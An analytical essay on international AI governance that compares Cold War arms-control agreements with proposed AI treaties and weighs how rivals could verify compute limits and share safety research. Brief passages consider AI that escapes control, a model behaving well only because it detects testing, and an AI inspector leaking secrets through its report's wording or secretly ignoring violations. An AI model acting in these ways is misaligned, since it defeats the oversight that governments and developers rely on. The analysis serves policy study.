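In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line between Washington and Moscow. Neither side had to give up any weapons, and neither could gain by cheating on the agreement. They used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies were doing. The hotline is the obvious precedent for an AI incident channel and shows that such a channel needs little trust, but it did not limit what either side built.

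The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The danger was fallout, which harmed the testing country's own citizens along with everyone else. Radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth.

The crisis was only one of the things that made this treaty possible. Talks had begun in 1958, and both sides stopped testing that year without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The negotiators then got stuck on underground tests, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, so each side could check compliance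 from outside the other's territory. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with breaking the long deadlock over inspections.

The treaty also required little of either country. Both had just finished large series of tests and could continue underground. Neither tested above ground again, but each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year. The treaty largely solved the fallout problem but did not restrain the arms race.

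Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales quotes, concludes from the Baruch Plan that preventing an arms race takes a large international coalition acting in good faith. That may be right about ending a race, but the agreements of 1963 were possible with much less because they required so little of the states involved.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons ought to be an easy case for the shared-interest argument, because a contagious germ can spread back to the country that released it. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His government thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and would mainly help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has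 no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Because the same kinds of laboratories and fermenters can produce vaccines, foreign governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

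In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and went on making biological weapons, including contagious ones that could have killed its own people. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a common danger restrains every state. A near-disaster evidently doesn't restrain a state whose leaders can hide it and think they can prevent the next one.

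Distrust helped keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their abandoned sites in December 1991. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but without inspections it could not show this convincingly.

### What differed between the cases

| | Baruch Plan | Hotline | Test ban | Biological weapons |
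|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Cuban crisis | Cuban crisis and fallout | None |
| Could others detect cheating? | Only with inspectors inside the country | Little to cheat on | Yes, from a distance | Rarely |
| Military value given up | Very high | None | Low | Low to Washington, high to Moscow |
| Position in the race | One side had the bomb | Each could devastate the other | Each could devastate the other | Both had large nuclear arsenals |
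| Outcome | No agreement | Both sides used it | Both sides kept it | Massive Soviet violation |

There are too few cases, and too much changed at once, to tell which difference mattered most. The Cuban crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign a treaty, but the one they signed required little of them and they could check compliance. Detection alone wasn't enough to secure restraint either, since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, when it was well behind in missiles, even though everyone could see the tests.

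A ban on frontier AI would most resemble the Baruch Plan, because states would have to give up something of great military value while one of them was ahead and cheating was hard to detect from outside. Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences that make AI harder to control than the bomb was: private companies develop most of it, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to picture than a bombed city. But in 2021 they thought relations among the great powers were at least less hostile than in 1946.

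The largest difference from AI is that nuclear weapons do not act on their own. Truman and Stalin feared each other's bombs far more than their own, so neither had much reason to stop unless the other did. A government that believes its own AI could escape its control has a reason to stop whatever its rival does. AI is closer in this respect to the fallout from nuclear tests, which contaminated milk in the country that ran them. But fallout was measurable, and the tests had already caused it. A catastrophic loss of control over AI hasn't happened, and a government that waits for proof of the danger may not be able to recover from it.

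The superpowers also found limits easier to accept once each could destroy the other even after being attacked. More bombs then added little, so they lost little by giving up some kinds of testing. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little strategic value. If they are right, rivals who wait until they feel secure enough to slow down, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, may never feel that secure.

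## What rivals can check and what they can share

The 1963 nuclear test ban worked partly because each side could detect the other's tests from outside. Training an AI model produces no fallout, and satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. Rivals who agree to limit AI development therefore need other ways to check on each other.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that shows a country is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. This is reasonable when the information involved isn't sensitive, but harder for frontier AI, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

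### What an inspector has to find out

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research, it helps to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the AI systems trained on them can do. Inspectors would start with the chips because they can count them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, because they are physical objects.

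Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared models and their outputs really come from the work that the developer reports?
2. Do those models, their data and their code meet the rules, for instance by passing a safety test?
3. Does the reported work account for all the computing in known data centres?
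4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or scattered chips that add up to one?

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating in known data centres but only 30 percent in hidden ones, the state will hide its chips and face a 30 percent risk of being caught. Better inspections of the known sites won't change that risk.

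Even good answers to all four questions show only that a country is keeping a technical rule. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed under a limit on computing power, or scored below a set level on a test of dangerous skills, but the model could still be dangerous if the limit or the test was badly chosen. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### How ready the checks are

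Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. The table adds on-site inspectors, as well as declarations that the other checks have to test.

| Check | Ready now? | How it could fail | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and training runs | Yes, if governments agree | A state leaves something out | Little |
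| Satellite images and power data | Yes | Small or disguised sites escape notice | Little |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries can't easily confirm what spies report | Little |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Nearly, with precedents in other fields | A small, loyal team keeps quiet or lies well | Little, mainly safe channels and legal protection |
| Inspectors in data centres | Not for AI, but nuclear inspection offers a model | They see machines, not computations | An agreement on access |
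| Power meters and other sensors | Not as a tested system | Small projects fit inside the margin of error | A few years of serious work |
| Network taps between chips | Not as a tested system | Somebody tampers with the device or disguises the traffic | A few years, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| Security features in chips | Partly | The supplier builds in a secret way around them | Probably longest, since owners may have to replace old chips |

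Several checks are better than one if the same trick doesn't defeat them all. Two independent checks that each catch cheating 70 percent of the time will together catch it 91 percent of the time. But power meters and network taps in a known data centre would both miss a hidden data centre.

The timing in the lower rows is uncertain. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think governments could already verify agreements to pool resources, but that checks on AI in weapons would still be limited after those five years because armed forces guard the details so closely. In *AI Verification*, Harack (April 2026) still described what the new tools could do rather than results from using them.

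Until the devices exist, governments can check broad limits better than detailed ones. Outsiders can see roughly how many data centres and power plants a country is building, but not whether a particular training run breaks a rule. An agreement that allowed some frontier training and banned the rest would therefore depend on methods nobody has yet tested at scale.

### People who might talk

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and large AI projects employ many people who could do it. If each member of a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 percent for a team of 200 and 18 percent for a team of 20.

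Staff on a secret project don't decide independently whether to talk. A state can choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people before a senior scientist defected. AI may also make leaks less likely, because a secret project needs fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

Inspectors can talk to staff as well as count machines. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see what might carry over to AI. One rule that could carry over easily is to presume that a country is breaking the agreement if it refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest making the refusal itself a violation,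 so that inspectors don't have to prove what happened at the site.

On-site inspection carries over less well from nuclear arms control to AI. Inspectors can measure uranium, but in a data centre they see rows of identical cabinets. They may also learn things the host would prefer to hide, such as how it protects the building, which a government that fears sabotage has good reason to worry about.

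### Watching the chips

Devices could show what the chips are doing. In the simplest system, sensors would measure the electricity a data centre uses, analysts would estimate how much computing that represents, and the owner would have to account for all of it with declared work. If the declared runs account for only 90 percent, the rest might be idle time or a secret project.

The weakness is that the margin of error grows with the size of the data centre. If the accounts are accurate to within 5 percent, an owner can hide the work of 500 chips at a site with 10,000, and the work of 5,000 at a site with 100,000, which is enough to count as large-scale AI under Baker and colleagues' definition. The owner can also exaggerate how much computing a declared run needs and secretly use the rest. To catch this, inspectors have to know how efficiently the work could have been done, and estimating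 that is still an open research problem.

Inspectors also have to check that the declared work is real. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training. Inspectors could then choose a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on a computer they trust and see whether they get the same result. If 5 percent of the stretches were fake, repeating 50 of them would catch at least one fake 92 percent of the time. But a developer might design data or code to pass this test, and Baker and colleagues list finding better ways to detect such fakes as an unsolved problem.

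A network tap is a device on the cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so the tap can compare this traffic with what the owner has declared. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centres. Both governments would have to examine the device first, the inspecting side to confirm that its reports are accurate and the host to confirm that it reveals no other information.

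Features built into the chips would provide the most certainty. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, is already common in some form, and chips could also log their work for confidential analysis. But China would have to trust that chips designed by American companies would not be used to spy on it or switch themselves off, and the United States would have to trust that China's own chips reported their work accurately.

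Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would avoid much of this. Each country installs simple devices in its data centres that are used only for verification. The two countries also build a separate data centre whose hardware and code both have inspected. Sensitive records go there for analysis, and only the verdict leaves. This looks like the most promising design for two governments that distrust each other, but they would have to start building it well before they needed it. In the models of pacing, a threat to race again works only if cheating is detected soon enough.

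Checking is itself risky because a system that monitors all large-scale computing concentrates information, and possibly power, in whoever runs it. If the monitoring devices can also switch chips off, Baker and colleagues want to require approval from several parties before anyone uses them to do so.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. A fixed limit on computing power therefore allows more capable AI each year, even if everyone obeys it.

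Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 chips for several months and that better methods halve the number of chips every year. After five years it would take about 3,100 chips, and after seven years fewer than 800. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips over months. On these numbers, the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for preparation would use up most of the time in which those checks could catch the project.

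Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller data centres, and eventually universities and ordinary businesses. Sensors would probably miss projects that small, and whistleblowers probably would too, because a few people could run one. Taps and chip features might still work, so they become more important as training gets cheaper, but they also need the most new hardware.

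Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss. They think their scheme can still work under these conditions, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If a developer divided 100,000 chips among 100 sites, inspectors would have to equip 100 places instead of one.

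Better methods also make hidden chips more dangerous. Plan A expects governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, then after about six years a hidden project with the other 1.5 percent could do what all of today's chips can do now, provided it learned the new methods. It might still not gain a decisive advantage, because everyone else would have the same methods and far more chips. But a project doesn't have to be ahead of anyone to build a system that escapes human control, so a hidden stock too small to win a race may still be big enough to cause a catastrophe.

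### Which safety research rivals can do together

Rivals who can't yet check each other might still share what they learn about safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four risks a state would take by sharing, across four kinds of work. These include protocols, which are agreed procedures such as a common way to report accidents; infrastructure, which means shared tools and computers; and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

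| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Lets a rival do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possibly about chips and data-centre security | Through hidden flaws in the tools |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Hardly | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, through general research tools | Possibly, though partners may notice | Possibly about existing systems | Through misuse or tampering |
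| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, if partners share ways to get more out of a model | Yes, for cyberattacks or weapons | Yes, if partners get access to models |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't rule out either of the harder ones. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the US and Soviet governments tested methods of nuclear verification together. Each side is also more likely to trust an AI verification tool it helped to build. To guard against hidden flaws, the partners could publish the design and pay outsiders to find mistakes.

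Evaluations require care because a good test is designed to bring out everything a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to many problems. That instruction helps testers find dangerous abilities and everyone else get better work out of the model.

Bucknall and colleagues rank these areas by risk and leave the benefits to later research, but the safest things to share may also be the least useful. A protocol is safe to write together largely because it records what both sides already know. The same would be true of the common definitions that Liu Chong wants, which could prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't help either country learn how to control a superintelligence.

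### Whether safety can be separated from capability

Geoffrey Hinton hopes that countries can share much more than definitions. In an interview with the Chinese publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says that making AI not want to take control is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. He would like each country to have a research institute with access to that country's best AI. The institutes would test ways of making AI benign and tell each other what worked, without revealing how the models work.

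Hinton says in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) that any country with a good method would happily share it. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he calls such work between the United States and China the "thin end of a wedge", a small start that might lead to more. He doesn't expect the United States to take part while Trump is president, and suggests that European countries, Singapore, South Korea and China begin without it.

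The best-known safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is evidence against a clean separation between safety work and work that improves performance. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and also to follow instructions, which makes it much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite the method as an example of this overlap.

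Hinton could answer that such a model has become more helpful without becoming smarter. That may be right, but a rival government cares about what it can do with the model. A general who can rely on an AI system to follow orders will give it more to do, so sharing a way to make AI dependable could strengthen the other side's army even if it made the system no smarter.

Some methods fit Hinton's description better. He suggests leaving material such as the diaries of serial killers out of the training data, and accepts that this means training on less data. A country that shared a list of what to leave out would hardly speed up its rival. Countries can also easily share warnings, such as a warning that a certain way of training makes models deceive their testers. Hinton's claim therefore seems true of some safety research but false of some of the most useful research, so somebody has to judge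 each method before sharing it.

A country that receives a method can test it on its own models rather than take anyone's word that it works, which is a strength of Hinton's plan. But a method that works on today's model may fail on a more capable one, and a model may behave well only because it detects the test.

Sharing can also weaken the case for restraint. In the stag hunt at the start, the risk of catastrophe lowered each state's payoff by 2, and each preferred to hold back if the other did. Suppose shared research reduces that loss to 0.5. Racing against a state that holds back is then worth 3.5 instead of 2, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Sharing helps states that were already racing, because each now gets 0.5 instead of −1, but it may undo an agreement between states that were both holding back. That risk doesn't justify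 keeping a safety method secret during a race, but it is a reason not to treat sharing as a substitute for limits.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals have shared safety technology before. The United States developed permissive action links, locks that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries benefited if a rogue officer couldn't start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

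John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly explained the idea of the locks on American nuclear weapons in December 1962, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own, so "shared" may overstate what happened. It is hard to say how much the Soviet locks owed to what the Soviets learned from the Americans. The case shows that a government may want its enemy's weapons to be safer, but it provides little evidence about whether a government would give real technical help.

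The comparison partly supports Hinton. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, just as removing some diaries from the training data doesn't make a model smarter. But engineers can test a lock by entering the wrong code, and nobody has an equally simple test of whether an AI system would try to take control. Engineers can also add a lock to a finished weapon, while many AI safety methods change how developers train the model. Explaining such a method properly may require its inventors and a close look at the system they used it on. The parts of AI safety most like the early locks are those simple enough to explain in a public speech.

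### AI as inspector or go-between

Some researchers in cooperative AI, the field that Allan Dafoe and his colleagues set out in 2020, hope that AI could eventually help rivals trust each other. For example, two governments could inspect a company by having an AI system on a sealed computer read its code, training records and model weights. The system would report only whether the company had broken the rules. The governments would then erase it, so unlike a human inspector, it would not remember what it had read.

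Both governments would have to trust this inspector. The country under inspection would fear that the system might leak its secrets, perhaps by hiding them in the wording of a report, while the other country would fear that the system had secret instructions to ignore certain violations. A country that trained the inspector alone could build in either behavior, and the other might not be able to detect it, because examining a model's billions of parameters doesn't reliably show what it will do.

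The two governments could build the inspector together, or each supply one and accept a verdict only if the two matched. They could run it in the jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, and limit its report to a single yes or no so that it could leak little. These precautions protect fairly well against leaks but less well against missed violations. If both sides know exactly how the inspector works, a government that wants to cheat can test ways of hiding a violation on a copy until one passes.

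The idea is also somewhat circular. Governments want an agreement because they can't be sure that a very capable AI system will do what its developers intend. If they could be sure of that for the inspector, they would have solved much of the problem that made them want inspections. They could probably avoid this by using a much weaker system, which can't plan a deception of its own, for narrow jobs such as comparing declared training code with the records of what ran. According to Digital Watch, Hinton hopes that benevolent AI will keep malevolent AI under control when people no longer can, but that would require far more trust in AI than using it as an inspector.

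AI could also help governments bargain. The test-ban talks stalled when Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Each government could have told a sealed AI system what it would really accept. If Washington would have accepted as few as five and Moscow as many as six, the system could have reported that a deal was possible without revealing either limit. If the limits really were seven and three, it could have reported that no deal was possible, which would have saved both sides time.

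Governments might lie to the go-between too. If they expect it to split the difference, each gains by overstating its demands, and if both do this, they can miss a deal that both would have accepted. A better system can't remove this incentive, because it comes from the bargaining itself. Each government would also have to reveal its real limits to a machine that the other side had helped to build.

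## Agreements that have been proposed

Inspections and shared research are of little use until governments agree on what to limit. Researchers have proposed agreements ranging from a worldwide halt to a compact based on safeguards that countries already have.

### A halt before superintelligence

In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an unusually detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid members to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the agreement would instead limit the amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that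 a chip performs.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models.

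Members would have 120 days to put every large group of AI chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden group of chips could do little harm at first. But better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, after two years the same sixteen chips could train a model as capable as one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in under three months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better ways of training general models. Governments would interview and keep track of the people able to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

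The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. Other states could join it, and some might later join the council. Taiwan is a special case because its company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

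The consensus rule creates a serious gap. The council must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also veto a ruling against itself, the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. The two powers would therefore depend mostly on their own spies to detect each other's violations.

Penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it without asking the council first, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 on Iran, which, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons. Between those two countries, this clause would amount to a treaty version of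 mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The most obvious objection is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this and admit that their plan gives up America's technological lead. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments can start with less demanding steps. These include promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals and, later, giving advance notice of large training runs. Such steps would be useful, but a government that agrees to announce a training run may still refuse to cancel it.

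### A pause that waits for danger signs

In November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in TIME. Its members, including at least the United States and China, could continue developing AI until it came too close to escaping control, at which point they would halt potentially unsafe training. Public AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would decide when AI had reached that point.

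*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes an agreement under which AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold. Any model above it, civilian or military, would need audits during development. Public auditors would test the model with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms would examine the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state where the developer works would have to halt development.

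The TIME article suggests letting a developer continue if it can show that the risk of losing control is below a limit such as 0.002 percent (1 in 50,000) a year, a figure the article takes from nuclear reactors. If a hundred models each independently carried that risk for ten years, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 2 percent.

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from how often its parts fail, but nobody can do the same for an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. If the institutes demanded proof that a model's risk was below 0.002 percent, they would have to stop every model large enough to need an audit. If they accepted weaker evidence, a model they approved could still exceed the limit.

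When the proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader objected that it claimed to offer a solution but left the crucial details to the institutes. The reply was that it was meant to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in many of the details, including when to pause. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* presents the condition as a strength, because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and the treaty would limit development only when serious threats get close.

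Scher and colleagues think waiting is a mistake. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and by then there will be more chips to find. Their argument is strong if dangerous abilities can appear without warning, but if those abilities appear gradually and tests detect them, the conditional treaty would give up far fewer benefits.

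An official trigger would at least give governments a definite line to agree on, and having such a line helped students cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But the students knew that crossing their line would have consequences, whereas a government could cross an official one believing that nothing would happen.

### One laboratory for everyone

A halt or a pause leaves open who should eventually build the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single institution, supported by its member states, should do so. The members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build narrow AI systems. Members would share the benefits of the consortium's work equitably.

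A joint laboratory is often called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded jointly by its member states. CERN has no monopoly on particle accelerators. An AI laboratory on the same pattern could pool money and talent for safety research, but companies and governments could go on racing outside it. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would combine a joint laboratory with a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) adds a global cap on computing power, so that no competitor could pressure the laboratory to hurry.

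Scholefield and colleagues describe a stricter version by Tolga Bilge, in which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP and no one, including that laboratory, could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The moratorium is also the hardest part to achieve, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they address neither its political feasibility nor the rules needed to enforce it. They offer MAGIC as a positive vision that could lay the groundwork for later regulation. Even with no rivals, the laboratory could lose control of the AI it built. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including any international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They might accept a globally monitored project at the end of the halt they propose, after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems.

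### A framework first and limits later

In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues. It proposes that states first agree on aims and institutions and then negotiate protocols with detailed duties. A core group of states would begin, and the rest could join later.

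According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan lists nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, addressing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about it. Under the plan, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level until there were adequate ways to control it.

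Countries that adopt a framework convention can put off binding commitments, and they may never agree on them. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. They were much faster with the ozone layer, adopting a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas accept that a framework convention has drawbacks and propose a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but include specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. They also advise naming the later protocols at the outset and setting timetables for negotiating them. The hybrid suits matters such as reporting accidents, but the United States and China don't agree on a limit to frontier AI, so it would still have to postpone the most important protocol.

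### A compact built on existing safeguards

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that starts from what governments already do. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, and his team presented it in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* reports their argument that aviation became safer because people learned from accidents, but some AI failures may be too large to allow a second chance.

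The compact covers four categories of extreme risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and large-scale manipulation of information. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the group found that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil and others are adopting complementary approaches to such risks. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) lists the tools that various governments are trying, such as safety tests before release, reporting duties and incident response plans.

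Similar domestic rules don't show that rivals will restrain AI development together. A country can test whether every model would help someone work with pathogens and still race to build the most capable one. Governments can also use the same words for different fears, as when Beijing warns of manipulation. The Strategic Foresight Group says countries can find common ground on the most dangerous risks even while they disagree about technology, trade and who should lead in AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

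That is plausible for pathogens, but existing safeguards mostly deal with dangers that governments already recognise, so they are a weak starting point for preventing a failure that has never happened.

### The five designs side by side

| Design | Who joins | What it forbids or requires | How members check | What happens to a violator | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | United States and China, then nearly all states | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits on research | Chip registers, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes | AI chips and the use of existing AI |
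| Conditional treaty | At least the United States and China | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is too high | Safety institutes, private auditors, chip and cloud records | Its own government must stop it | Freedom to develop AI until danger is close |
| Joint laboratory (MAGIC) | States that sign | No advanced AI outside the laboratory | Left for later rules | Members enforce the moratorium, by rules still to be written | An equitable share of the benefits |
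| CIGI's framework convention | A core group, then all states | Riskier AI only in a joint laboratory, and none above an unacceptable risk | Tests and security rules, with details in protocols | A body for settling disputes | Shared benefits |
| Global Compact | Major powers and other states | Builds on safeguards already in use | At present, national tests and reports | At present, national penalties | Common safeguards against extreme risks |

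The designs can be combined. CIGI's plan already contains a joint laboratory, and a framework convention could include the conditional treaty as a protocol.

### Whether the designs change the incentives

A joint laboratory does the most to reduce what a state could gain by winning the race, because its members would own the result together. MIRI's proposed halt would forbid any state from taking that gain, but a state that cheated would have no competitors and would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to prevent a breakout.

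The conditional treaty would not reduce the advantage of reaching superintelligence first. States give up little by signing it while the danger seems distant, but the pause would begin just when the leading state was closest to superintelligence and had the most to gain by continuing. The framework convention would reduce that advantage only once states had agreed to set up its laboratory, and the compact's existing safeguards hardly affect it.

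MIRI's halt would make cheating easiest to detect, despite the veto over inspections, because foreign inspectors would monitor the chips continuously. Under the conditional treaty, a country may have to rely on its rival's auditors. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect safety institutes may be able to run their most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and a government eager to win could pressure its own institute. A joint laboratory would let each member's staff see the work inside it, but members would still have to search for secret projects elsewhere.

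In the earlier model of a moratorium, the trailing state was the hardest to persuade. MIRI's draft offers China something it wants, the advanced AI chips that the United States now withholds. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, though China could run the chips it bought only under inspection and within the training limits. The United States would give up the export controls that Amodei wants to keep, but American companies wouldn't have to share the stronger models they already own.

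The conditional treaty might appeal even more to a follower. If the pause applies once a model reaches a set level of capability, the leader has to stop there while the follower can keep advancing until it reaches the same level. China could catch up without breaking any rule, which is a good reason for Beijing to sign and for Washington to refuse.

### Sharing the benefits

A promise to share the benefits can make racing less attractive to both sides. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a state that races alone has to give its rival 30 percent of its gain. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth 1.2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual racing. Each state then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. With these numbers, any share above 25 percent has this effect.

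Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a state that has just gained a decisive advantage can refuse to keep it. A joint laboratory partly solves this by making the members co-owners before any state gains such an advantage. But the country that hosts the computers could seize them, and a member could withdraw its scientists once they had learned enough to continue the work alone. The laboratory would therefore need safeguards against its own members as well as outsiders.

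For states without frontier AI, access to AI matters more than a share in winning the race. MIRI's draft agreement would let only members own large clusters of AI chips, but non-members could rent computing power from them. A laboratory could let members use its models online without giving them copies, which would spread the benefits while keeping the most dangerous capabilities secure.

Trade could also give states a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries meeting its safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade. The plan would work best if the United States and China both took part, since few countries could do without access to both markets. Scholefield and colleagues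 consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, ahead of joint research.

### Whether an agreement would concentrate power

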